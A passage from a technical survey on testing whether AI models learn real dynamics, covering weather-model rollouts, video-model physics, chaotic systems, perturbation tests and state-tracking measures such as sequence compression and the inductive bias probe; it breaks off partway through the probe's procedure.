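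In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble forecasts from FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025. They compared the 41 storms, out of 53, that appeared in enough of each model's forecasts. For about 90 per cent of these, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did. FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, although it reproduced the tendency of stronger winds to go with lower pressure.

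The 2025 storms were new to FGN, but it had trained on decades of weather that included cyclones of every category, like the FourCastNet networks trained on the full data. Its forecasts therefore don't show whether it can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Accurate positions wouldn't show this either, because the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones also predicted the storms' paths well. Testing whether FGN can extrapolate would require training it again without the strong cyclones.

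AI models need not underestimate winds either. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of past cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. This shows the value of better data on strong cyclones, but not how well the model would forecast them if they were left out of its training.

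### Asking video models for a particular gravity

Outside testers usually cannot retrain a video generator or inspect its training data, but they can prompt it to show a range of physical conditions, including some that are rare in ordinary footage. In 2024, Kang and colleagues proposed that video models imitate the most similar training case instead of applying a general law. The models from that time are long out of date, but testers can check whether newer ones do the same.

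*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compares this prediction with another. If most footage shows objects falling with an acceleration between 5 and 15 metres per second squared, and the tester asks for 25, a model that follows the request produces 25. One that imitates the nearest familiar case produces 15, and one that falls back on a default produces a value closer to a fixed number, such as the Earth's 9.8.

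The researchers mostly used text prompts and generated several videos from each, using different random seeds, which are numbers that set the noise generation starts from. A program tracked the moving object and calculated its acceleration from its path. This method was almost exact in tests on simulated videos with known physics.

Neither prediction fitted the results. With one seed, the model CogVideoX produced an acceleration of about 11.4 for every request between 5 and 15, and with another seed it produced about 7.1. These average 9.25, which is close to the Earth's gravity, so a tester who looked only at averages could easily miss that the acceleration didn't change with the request.

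The evidence is limited. The study covers three older open models and six physical parameters, and in 10 of the 18 combinations no video showed motion clear enough to measure. Only five combinations allowed an estimate of how the output changed with the request. Three of these ruled out a faithful response, but only one was precise enough to show practically no response. A model might also fail because it does not connect the words of the request with the physics. The researchers could check this properly for only one model, by giving it frames that implied the right motion, and it did no better.

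Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, tested eight video models on 40 tasks that range from pendulums to melting ice. Each task gives the model an opening picture and a description of what should happen. The scoring program measures quantities that do not depend on the scale of the picture, such as the ratio of a thrown ball's greatest height to the horizontal distance it travels, which should be one quarter when the ball is thrown at 45 degrees. On synthetic videos that obey the physical laws, the physics measurements gave an average score of 97.53 out of 100.

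The best model, Seedance 2.5, had an overall score of 57.76. This score combines physics with a smaller contribution from visual consistency, and the physics is not counted if a video is too inconsistent. A low score may therefore mean that an object vanished or the event never happened. In free fall, every video passed the consistency check, so inconsistency does not explain the average score of only 26.61. Consistency accounts for 12 to 15 of those points, which implies a physics score of about 14 to 17 out of 100.

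These tasks do not withhold a regime. Falling objects are common in ordinary video, so the low score on free fall shows that the models fail under conditions that probably appeared many times in their training data. High scores are harder to interpret. All eight models scored above 93 on a task in which water settles at the same level in connected vessels, but a model could do that by reproducing what still water usually looks like.

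## Checking long-run behaviour and responses to disturbance

A model that accurately predicts the next moment in a familiar regime can still fail when it runs for a long time or when something disturbs the system. Long rollouts and deliberate disturbances test for these failures. Long rollouts are hard to judge because, in many systems, even a perfect model's predictions soon diverge from the system's actual behaviour.

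### Error growth in chaotic systems

Suppose a tester has the exact equations of a chaotic system but starts them from a state that is wrong by a small distance d₀. While the error remains small, it grows on average as

d(t) ≈ d₀ e^(λt)

The number λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. If it is positive, nearby trajectories separate exponentially. It is zero for a frictionless pendulum swinging back and forth, because a slightly wrong release angle gives a slightly wrong period, so the error grows only in proportion to time.

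The Lorenz system has three variables and a positive exponent:

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system's largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.904, so an initial error of one millionth grows to 1 after ln(1,000,000)/0.904, or about 15.3 units of time. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 7.6 units.

Once the true and predicted trajectories have become unrelated, mean squared error can rank models in the wrong order. A perfect model's error is then twice the system's variance, while a model that always predicts the average has an error equal to the variance, so the second model scores better.

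Single-step tests avoid this problem but barely test the instability. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, calculate that errors in the Lorenz system grow by a factor of only 1.009 in a typical training step of 0.01 time units.

### Measures of long-run behaviour

Testers can instead let the model run freely and compare its overall behaviour with the system's. They usually discard the start of each rollout, as *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes, so that the result depends less on the starting state. They can then compare three things.

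The first is occupancy, the share of time spent in each region of state space. The Wasserstein distance between two occupancies is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If a system spends half its time at 0 and half at 10, and a model spends 60 per cent at 0 and 40 per cent at 10, then a tenth of the probability has to move 10 units, so the distance is 1.

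The second is the power spectrum, which gives the strength of variation at each frequency. The third is the full set of Lyapunov exponents, one for each state variable. For the Lorenz system, they are about 0.90, 0 and −14.57, and the negative one describes how quickly trajectories converge on the attractor.

Each measure misses some errors. Shuffling the snapshots of a rollout destroys the order of the motion but leaves its occupancy unchanged. Running a recording backwards preserves the occupancy and the power spectrum but reverses the signs of the Lyapunov exponents. In Zhang and Gilpin's test, context parroting matched the shape of the attractors most closely, but Hemmer and colleagues point out that its repeating output cannot have a positive exponent or a broad power spectrum.

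Göring and colleagues use these comparisons to define two errors. For the statistical error, they start the system and the model from the same state and compare their occupancies using a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over many one-dimensional projections of the data. They then integrate this distance over all starting states in the region of interest.

Their topological error is the share of starting states for which the model fails at least one of three conditions:

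1. Every Lyapunov exponent has the right sign.
2. The largest exponent is within a set percentage of the true one.
3. The model ends up close to the right attractor in state space.

A model of the Duffing oscillator that sends every ball to the left-hand valley would pass the first two conditions everywhere, because the two valleys have the same exponents. It would fail the third for every ball that should stop on the right, giving a topological error of about one half. Göring and colleagues prove that when a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin.

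### Accurate steps and the wrong attractor

A low test error does not guarantee the right long-run behaviour. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks to output the rates of change in the Lorenz system, using 10,000 points from one trajectory. One network had an average relative error below 5 per cent on 8,000 test points. But when it ran freely, it produced a trajectory unlike almost any true one, and the distribution of states it visited was a Wasserstein distance of 18.97 from the true distribution. Its negative Lyapunov exponent was also wrong, but its largest was roughly right, so a tester who checked only the largest would have missed the fault.

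The researchers then trained networks to match the Jacobian as well, a table of how strongly each rate of change responds to a small change in each variable. The error in the rates stayed about the same, but the Wasserstein distance fell to 0.68. It also fell for two other network designs, from 1.36 to 0.14 and from 10.54 to 1.31.

Park and colleagues explain this using a property called shadowing, which means that some true trajectory stays close to the model's trajectory throughout. When this happens, the model's small errors do limited harm. The researchers prove that shadowing occurs for an idealised class of chaotic systems, provided the model matches both the rule and its Jacobian along its own path. But the true trajectory may be rare and unrepresentative, so they had to assume it was typical. In a system where this assumption fails, training on the Jacobian did not produce the right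 statistics.

A tester rarely has the true Jacobian of a real system. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) instead train the model to reproduce how groups of neighbouring data points spread out or draw together. On three simulated systems, this made the learned Jacobians much more accurate and gave long-run statistics about as good as those from the best existing methods.

Kang and colleagues found that matching the Jacobian is not always enough to reproduce a system's long-run behaviour. They used a version of Lorenz 96, a simple stand-in for the atmosphere with coupled slow and fast variables. When they increased the external forcing, models trained on the Jacobian settled into violent motion that the true system does not show. Models also trained on how the Jacobian changes from place to place did not.

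Their results for the simpler Lorenz system show that ordinary test error can still be useful. A network trained only on single steps left the attractor altogether, and its error on held-out steps was 126 times that of the best model. The error looked small on its own, but comparing it with the best model's would have given reason to suspect a problem.

Training for a better forecast score can damage the dynamics. Many models forecast a range of outcomes, and common scores penalise a range that misses the true outcome or is too wide. Chaos widens the range at every step. Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*, show that training over several steps can therefore improve the score by weakening the chaos in the model. They attribute this to the usual approximation in such training, which treats the spread of outcomes as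 a bell curve. Scoring each forecast and then correcting the model's state with the new observation largely prevented the damage.

### Two years of simulated weather

Real models can fail more obviously in long rollouts. Lehmann and colleagues also ran their nine AI weather models for two simulated years, or 2,920 steps of six hours. FourCastNet's values began to grow without limit after just over a week. Only Aurora, SFNO, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM avoided this in every variable tested, but Pangu-Weather eventually settled into a nearly constant global state with no seasons.

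A realistic seasonal cycle may be weak evidence that a model has learned the dynamics. Researchers gave Aurora and AIFS the weather of 1 January 2021 but set the date to 1 June. Within days, both models' temperatures had shifted to the seasonal cycle for June. The real atmosphere would also respond to June sunlight, but land and sea would take weeks or months to warm, so the models seem to get the season mostly from the date.

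### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested whether AI weather models reflect the direction of time. They trained one network to predict the weather a day ahead and another of the same design to predict it a day earlier. They then ran each network for many days on its own output. They used a standard measure of pressure patterns about five kilometres up, and counted a prediction as skilful while its departures from normal had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. The forecasts were skilful for 9.1 days and the backward predictions for 6.5.

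The second figure is surprising because friction and mixing erase differences between states, so running a system backwards means recovering differences that have almost vanished. In the Lorenz system, a small error grows by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time going forwards, but by about two million going backwards, because the Lyapunov exponent of −14.57 becomes +14.57. When the researchers ran the equations of such systems backwards on a computer, the results quickly diverged.

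The real-weather data come from a reconstruction that is continually corrected with observations, and these corrections might have made backward prediction easier. The researchers therefore repeated the test on data from PlaSim, a simplified climate simulation without such corrections. Backward prediction still worked, though it did worse relative to forecasting than it had on the real-weather data.

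The AI models also lacked the butterfly effect, a failure that Selz and Craig had reported in 2023. In the strict sense used here, the term means that errors in the smallest air movements grow very fast and spread to larger ones, so the smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first. Each further improvement in measurement then adds less forecast time, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. In the physics-based model ICON, the tiniest disturbances to the wind grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The AI models were still sensitive to the starting state, but small disturbances grew at a steady exponential rate whatever their size, as in the Lorenz system.

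Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast processes. To test this, they trained networks with the same design on a version of Lorenz 96 with 8 slow and 256 fast variables, varying only the training data. The table compares results on the slow variables for the two extremes of training data.

| | Slow variables only, every tenth time step | All variables, every time step |
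|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Accurate | About 7 times worse |
| Backward predictions | Skilful | Blow up, as the equations do |
| Growth of tiny errors | Steady exponential | Rapid and butterfly-like |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | About an eighth of the true value | Close to the true value |

The better forecaster would fail Göring and colleagues' second condition badly, because its largest exponent is almost 90 per cent too small. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, its small exponent and its good forecasts have the same cause. The model learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without reproducing the fast variables, which are the main source of error growth.

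Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its developers had trained separate versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the steps became shorter, small disturbances began to grow as in the butterfly effect, but the period of skilful forecasting fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

Part of that fall may have a simpler cause, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps per day and each step adds some error. But extra steps alone don't seem to produce the butterfly-like growth, because networks trained only on the slow variables in the Lorenz 96 experiments lacked it even at the shortest step. The researchers also avoid calling the growth in Pangu-Weather a true butterfly effect. The one-hour version produced more small-scale variation than the real atmospheric data contain, and its errors did not always grow fastest where it was raining, whereas errors in physics-based models do.

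A model can therefore forecast better while representing the physics less faithfully. The 24-hour version is the better choice for forecasting next week's weather. But its insensitivity to tiny errors makes it poorly suited to estimating how far ahead the weather can be predicted, and the researchers think that missing small-scale processes could matter most in long-term climate simulations.

These results don't mean that the models replay stored weather. Forecasting by finding similar past weather would require about 10³⁰ years of records, according to one earlier estimate, whereas AI models train on about 40 years. Backward prediction is a useful test only for systems that lose energy or information. A frictionless pendulum follows the same law forward and backward in time, so a correct model of it should predict the past as well as the future.

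### Shaking a pendulum

A long undisturbed rollout doesn't test how a model responds to a disturbance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this for six video models in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They trained the models further on 5,206 simulated videos of a hanging lamp as an earthquake shakes the ceiling sideways. The lamp is in effect a pendulum with a moving pivot. The training objective included no physical laws. Each model had to generate 12 seconds of video from the first frame and a record of the shaking.

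The researchers then took 24 new cases and halved, replaced or stopped the shaking after six seconds, which gave 63 altered versions. For each version, they divided the error in the predicted change of motion by the size of the true change. A model passed if the result was below 0.5 and the correlation was positive. The best model, Wan, passed in 60 of the 63 versions. Four others passed in 53 to 63, and the sixth, SANA, passed in only 27.

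Passing this test shows that the predicted motion depends on the shaking in roughly the right way, but a model using a simplified law might do nearly as well. The researchers therefore looked for a subtler effect, which is that a pendulum takes longer to complete larger swings. Most swings in the training videos were small, so this effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement there. After seeing two seconds of a true swing, five of the six models reproduced the effect.

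A model could have copied the period from those two seconds. To rule this out, the researchers replaced them with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but had the same period at every amplitude. If the models had only been copying, their predicted period would no longer have varied with amplitude, but most of that variation remained.

Here too, models with lower error did not always follow physical laws more closely. Removing a small trained component from one version of Wan made its error 4.5 times as large, yet it still passed every test of the pendulum's laws. Two networks trained from scratch had about half of Wan's error on familiar kinds of video, but when they started from a single picture of the lamp at 45 or 60 degrees, they could not even preserve its shape. In a separate test with a rocking block, supplying the true recent motion reduced the error, but the predicted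 block still lost far too little speed when it hit the floor.

The study does not show that ordinary video teaches these laws. Before the extra training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. All the training videos also included shaking, so the models had already seen thousands of examples of the kind of disturbance used to test them.

### What undisturbed data leave out

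Some effects of a disturbance can't be predicted from recordings of the undisturbed system. The equation for a frictionless pendulum does not contain the mass of the weight, so a 100-gram weight and a 1-kilogram weight on equal rods swing identically, but the same tap changes the lighter one's speed ten times as much. A model trained on undisturbed swings may predict the motion exactly when given the speed after the tap, but it can't learn what speed the tap produces, however many of those swings it is trained on.

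García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, raise the same problem for models that might guide brain stimulation. They simulated simple systems with two stable states, in which a variable x changes at the rate

−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu

plus random noise. Here u is the outside input and b is the system's sensitivity to it. When u is zero, b has no effect, so systems that differ only in b produce the same kind of data.

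The researchers trained two identical networks on 60 such systems, one using undisturbed trajectories and the other using trajectories with random pulses. They then fitted each network to 20 new systems by adjusting three numbers. Given only two to five measurements from a new system, the network trained with pulses predicted that system's responses better than the other network did.

Pulses also push a system into unusual states, which might itself have helped the network. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained one network on unusual states without inputs and another on inputs applied in ordinary states. With two measurements, the error in the predicted rate of change was 3.12 for the first network and 1.61 for the second, so training with inputs mattered more than training on unusual states.

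A model can pass a test with a single disturbance without having learned how the system responds. In one example, the network trained without pulses correctly predicted that a pulse would push the system into its other stable state. But its predicted rates of change hardly depended on the input, and it predicted many switches for pulses too weak to cause them. A tester should therefore vary the strength of the disturbance and compare the model's whole response curve with the system's.

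The experiment used a very favourable setting. The networks received exact rates of change with no measurement noise, and the one trained without pulses could not learn what an input does. With about eight measurements, a simple equation of the right form, fitted only to the new system, did as well as the network trained with pulses.

### The causal argument

Undisturbed data is sometimes not enough to tell which of two variables affects the other. Suppose two switches, A and B, are each on half the time and agree 90 per cent of the time. The recordings are equally consistent with A controlling B and B controlling A. Turning A on by hand gives a 90 per cent chance that B is on if A controls B, but leaves the chance at 50 per cent if B controls A. More generally, by the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone are almost never enough to determine the effects of every intervention.

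Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a decision, such as a prediction, after someone has intervened on its environment. The agent's regret is how much worse its decision is, on average, than the best possible one. They prove that if the regret is small for a wide enough range of interventions, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. For small regrets, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and when the regret is zero, the model is exact.

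The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment. This holds for a weather forecast but not for a robot's movements, although the researchers expect that they could extend the proof.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore it.
- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of them.

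The result also allows exceptions for finely balanced environments in which a variable has no effect on the best decision.

No tester can try every intervention. Success on a limited set is evidence of partial causal knowledge, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer interventions to reveal a less complete model. The theorem is also about the information in the agent's decisions, however the agent produces them, so a lookup table like Block's with the best decision for every intervention would satisfy it.

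The theorem implies that no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these interventions if the training data and the learner's assumptions don't determine the causal structure. In the example of the two switches, someone has to flip one or know how they are wired.

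## Testing whether the model tracks the system's state

A model can learn the right dynamics and still predict badly if it loses track of the system's state. Two checks on its predictions can test for this. The predictions must be the same after any histories that lead to the same state, because the future depends only on the state. They must also differ at some point when histories lead to different states, though perhaps only many steps later.

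### A walker on five positions

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 in a row of five. At each step the walker moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays (S), but cannot step off either end. A model receives the moves so far and predicts which moves are possible next.

The histories R and RRL both lead to position 2, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. The history RR leads to position 3. All three moves are legal from both positions, so testing only the next move cannot distinguish them. Of the nine possible two-move continuations, only LL distinguishes them, because it is legal from 3 but not from 2.

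The walker is a deterministic finite automaton. Such a system has finitely many states, a finite list of inputs, a starting state and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. Some states are accepting, which here means that every move so far was legal. The walker's six states are the five positions and a reject state for any history that contains an illegal move.

Two histories of a system are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, a finite automaton can describe the system if and only if its histories fall into finitely many classes of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, so for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

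In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) base a test on this theorem. They first show that a model which always identifies exactly the legal next moves must also identify exactly which longer continuations are legal. Getting the next moves nearly right is much weaker evidence that a model tracks the state. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns until a grid with 1,000 rows is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

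### Sequence compression and sequence distinction

Sequence compression measures whether a model treats histories alike when they lead to the same state. For the experiments on street maps described below, the procedure was:

1. Pick a state at random, and two different histories of equal length that lead to it.
2. Let the model generate 30 continuations of the first history, using only moves to which it gives a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01.
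3. Check whether the model also gives each of those moves a probability above ε after the second history.
4. Score the pair 1 if every move passes and 0 if any move fails, then average over many pairs.

Sequence distinction uses two different states, with one history for each. The relevant continuations are those that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last move, such as LL for positions 3 and 2. Vafa and colleagues call this set the boundary between the states. The model has a boundary of its own, made up of the continuations that it accepts after the first history and rejects, at the last move, after the second. Two scores compare them:

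recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history only

precision = share of the model's boundary that is truly legal from the first state only

Both boundaries can be enormous, so the researchers searched for true differences within five moves and used 30 samples to estimate the model's boundary.

A tester needs to measure both compression and distinction. A model of the walker that always predicts "stay" never makes an illegal move. It scores perfectly on compression because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A memoriser that stores each history separately would fail on compression, because after R it would allow only what followed R in its data.

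### Taxi routes and Othello

Vafa and colleagues turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of the start, the destination and the direction of each turn, such as north or south-west. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes under simulated traffic, or random walks. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games.

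The taxi models did very well on the usual test. Their most likely next move was almost always legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. The models did worse on the new measures. For the last column of the table, there was a 10 per cent chance that the tester would replace each of the model's moves with a random legal one.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes or games | Valid with detours |
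|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Routes in simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Artificial Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

Models trained on varied, aimless behaviour did far better than those trained on purposeful behaviour. The random-walk model had the most data, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model, but quantity cannot explain the whole difference. The simulated-traffic model had the same design and processed more text than the random-walk model, because it went through its data five times, yet it did worse. Even for the random-walk model, only 74 per cent of routes were valid when the tester replaced 75 per cent of its moves.

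Some recall scores may be low because the model gives a low probability to moves that it has learned are valid. Shortest routes rarely include a turn away from the destination, so a model trained only on them may give such a turn a probability below 0.01 even if it has learned that the street exists. A model trained on championship Othello games may do the same with legal but foolish moves. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because the tester supplies the unusual moves and the model fails only if its own moves are invalid.

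The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only where a route could not otherwise continue. The map contained flyovers above other streets and streets that ran in impossible directions. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that occasional errors in following a correct map could not explain the model's routes.

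### A good map and a poor score

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute that conclusion. They read the random-walk model's position from its internal activity at the end of each history. In 146 pairs from the compression test, they recovered the correct intersection from both histories every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model had represented the two histories as leading to the same place, but its predictions diverged later in the continuation.

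To check this, the researchers changed only the destination for fixed pairs of 12-move histories. Compression was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. Over the same range, illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Continuously strengthening the model's internal representation of the correct position raised its ordinary compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so poor tracking of the position accounted for some of the failures, though perhaps not all.

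The scoring rule makes long continuations especially hard. Thirty continuations of 60 moves contain 1,800 moves, and a single failure gives a score of 0. If failures were independent, a model that failed on one move in 2,600 would pass only about half the time. A tester should report compression separately for short and long continuations. Failure on short ones suggests that the model did not recognise the shared state, while failure only on long ones suggests that it lost track of the state during the continuation.

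This defence applies only to models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read 99.6 per cent of intersections from the random-walk model, but only 13 per cent from the model trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent from the one trained on simulated traffic. Even if a model has a good internal map, its failures on detours still matter to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

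The scores also depend heavily on ε. For the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues found the following:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A high threshold rejects legal moves to which the model assigns a low probability, and a very low one accepts illegal moves. No threshold gives a perfect score on both measures, as the researchers point out, but the model looks much better at 0.0001 than at their usual 0.01. A tester should therefore choose the threshold in advance or report results for several.

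Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained new models on the random walks for six passes instead of one. A standard model scored 0.65 on compression, and a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71. With 75 per cent random detours, the second model produced valid routes 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the standard model. But when Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released models, the standard model scored 0.52 on compression and the other scored 0.56. On this measure, the standard model was no better than the original random-walk model.

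### State tracking in language models

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. Each clue rules out some seating plans, and the state is the set of plans that remain. Two different lists of clues can leave the same set, so a model should judge any further clue the same way after either list. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but gave consistent answers for only 21 per cent of pairs of lists. The best of the eight models scored 53 per cent. These models are long out of date, and a pair counted as inconsistent if a model's judgements differed on any of up to five further clues. If the errors were independent, GPT-4's score would correspond to disagreement on about 27 per cent of those clues.

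Another approach is to ask the model for the system's state and check whether what could happen next from that state could also happen from the real one. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and asked for the resulting board. They then generated four-move continuations that were legal on the model's board and checked them on the real one. The share that were legal on the real board fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves of play to 0.015 after 50. This measure is more informative than counting misplaced pieces, because a board missing only a king is almost correct by that count, but chess can't be played from it. The result depends on how the tester words the request, and a model that fails to write out the board correctly may still have tracked it.

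Newer models also track the state less accurately over long histories. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models a grid of about 250 cells, the rules for changing it and a list of changes, and asked for the final grid. The models could reason at length but could not run code. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95 per cent of cases after one change and in 13 per cent after 64. A constant error rate of about 3 per cent per change would produce a similar fall, so a model can score low on a long history even if it handles single changes well.

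Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of change. Over histories of 8 to 64 changes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 79 of 96 cases when each change recoloured a connected region, but in only 17 of 96 when regions grew or shrank by a layer. Since Xu and colleagues supplied the rules, their test measures how well a model applies known dynamics, not whether it can learn them from data.

Sometimes a model cannot distinguish two states because its input doesn't show how they differ. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests this with 800 pairs of cases from Android apps. In each pair, the screen and the next action are the same, but something hidden differs, such as the text on the clipboard, so the action has a different result. A model that receives only the screen and the action must make the same prediction for both cases, so at least one prediction will be wrong. Adding the full history fixed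 only some of the failures, while supplying the hidden state directly fixed most of them. Comparing the two separates failures to work out the hidden state from failures to predict the action's result.

### Causal states in random systems

Sorting continuations into legal and illegal is not enough to tell apart the states of a random system. Suppose rain follows a wet day 70 per cent of the time and a dry day 20 per cent of the time. Every sequence of wet and dry days is possible, so the Myhill-Nerode definition puts all histories in one class, even though the chance of rain tomorrow depends on today's weather.

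Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, groups histories by probability instead. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

The example has two causal states, one for histories that end with a wet day and one for those that end with a dry day. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, and that no other grouping of histories that does so is as simple. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event regularly follows another, and doesn't imply anything about the effects of interventions.

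The tester can then compare the probabilities the model gives after different histories. A weather model should give the same probabilities after "dry, wet" as after "wet, wet, wet", with a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 49 per cent chance of rain on both of the next two days. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, extend the Myhill-Nerode equivalence to language models in a similar way.

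Two probabilities from a neural network are almost never exactly equal, so the tester has to treat them as matching when they are within some tolerance. This can make it impossible to sort forecasts into separate groups of matches. With a tolerance of 7 percentage points, for example, a forecast of 65 per cent matches both 60 and 70 per cent, but 60 and 70 do not match each other.

Even a simple random system can have infinitely many causal states. Suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, then tosses the chosen coin repeatedly. The order of the results doesn't matter, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" belong to the same causal state, and after either one the chance of heads is about 61 per cent. But that chance is different for every combination of the number of heads and the number of tails, so there is no limit to the number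 of states. Here the state is a degree of belief about which coin was picked, and researchers have looked for such beliefs in networks' internal activity.

### Choosing the right states

All these tests require the tester to know which histories lead to the same state, which can be difficult even in a game with written rules. Two chess games may reach the same arrangement of pieces with the same player to move, yet only one may still allow castling. Earlier repetitions of a position can also affect whether the game is a draw. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that most apparent matches between positions disappeared once the comparison included such details. A tester who matched games by the pieces alone would mark a correct model as inconsistent. For the weather or an economy, nobody has a complete list of states to match.

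A model may also need fewer distinctions than the full set of states provides. Manhattan's intersections fall into only 104 groups if the sole criterion is which moves are legal next. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model represents intersections from the same group similarly, so when it briefly confuses two of them its next move is usually still legal. (The inductive bias probe, which tests how a model's knowledge carries over to new tasks, has revealed a similar tendency to group states by their legal next moves.)

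Whether a coarser grouping is good enough depends on how the model will use it. On a row of 1,000 positions, the walker's next ten moves depend only on whether an end is within ten steps and, if so, which end and how far away it is, so 21 groups are enough to predict them. But a model that stored only the group could not keep it up to date, because a walker in the middle group might be 11 steps from the end or 400. The 21 groups are enough only if the model can recompute the position each time, for example from the full list of moves.

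A model can keep other coarse groupings up to date without knowing the walker's exact position. To track only whether the position is even, it can reverse its answer after every L or R and leave it unchanged after a stay. This model would fail the distinction test on positions 2 and 4, although it makes no mistakes on its own task. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar example, a machine that remembers only whether it has read an even number of 1s, to argue that the target computation determines what a state must preserve.

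## Testing whether the knowledge carries over to new tasks

A model may keep track of a system's state and predict it well, yet be unable to use that knowledge for anything else. The usual illustration is the step from Kepler to Newton. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These rules predict where a planet will be on any date. Isaac Newton's law gives the force between the planet and the sun:

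F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, this formula implies Kepler's ellipses, but it also applies to cases the ellipses don't cover. Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit has a squared speed of GM/r, where M is the sun's mass, and it would need 2GM/r to escape. Halving M reduces the escape speed to the planet's current speed, so the planet would escape and never return.

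To test for this kind of knowledge, researchers give the model a new task that depends on the same state, with too few examples to learn the task from scratch, and examine what it predicts for cases the examples don't cover.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure, the inductive bias probe. The tester first proposes a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. If the number of states is finite, the probe then works as follows:

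1. Toss a coin for each state to give it a label of 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 input sequences and label each one according to its state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which means continuing its training on them.
4. Record the copy's predictions for held-out inputs.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

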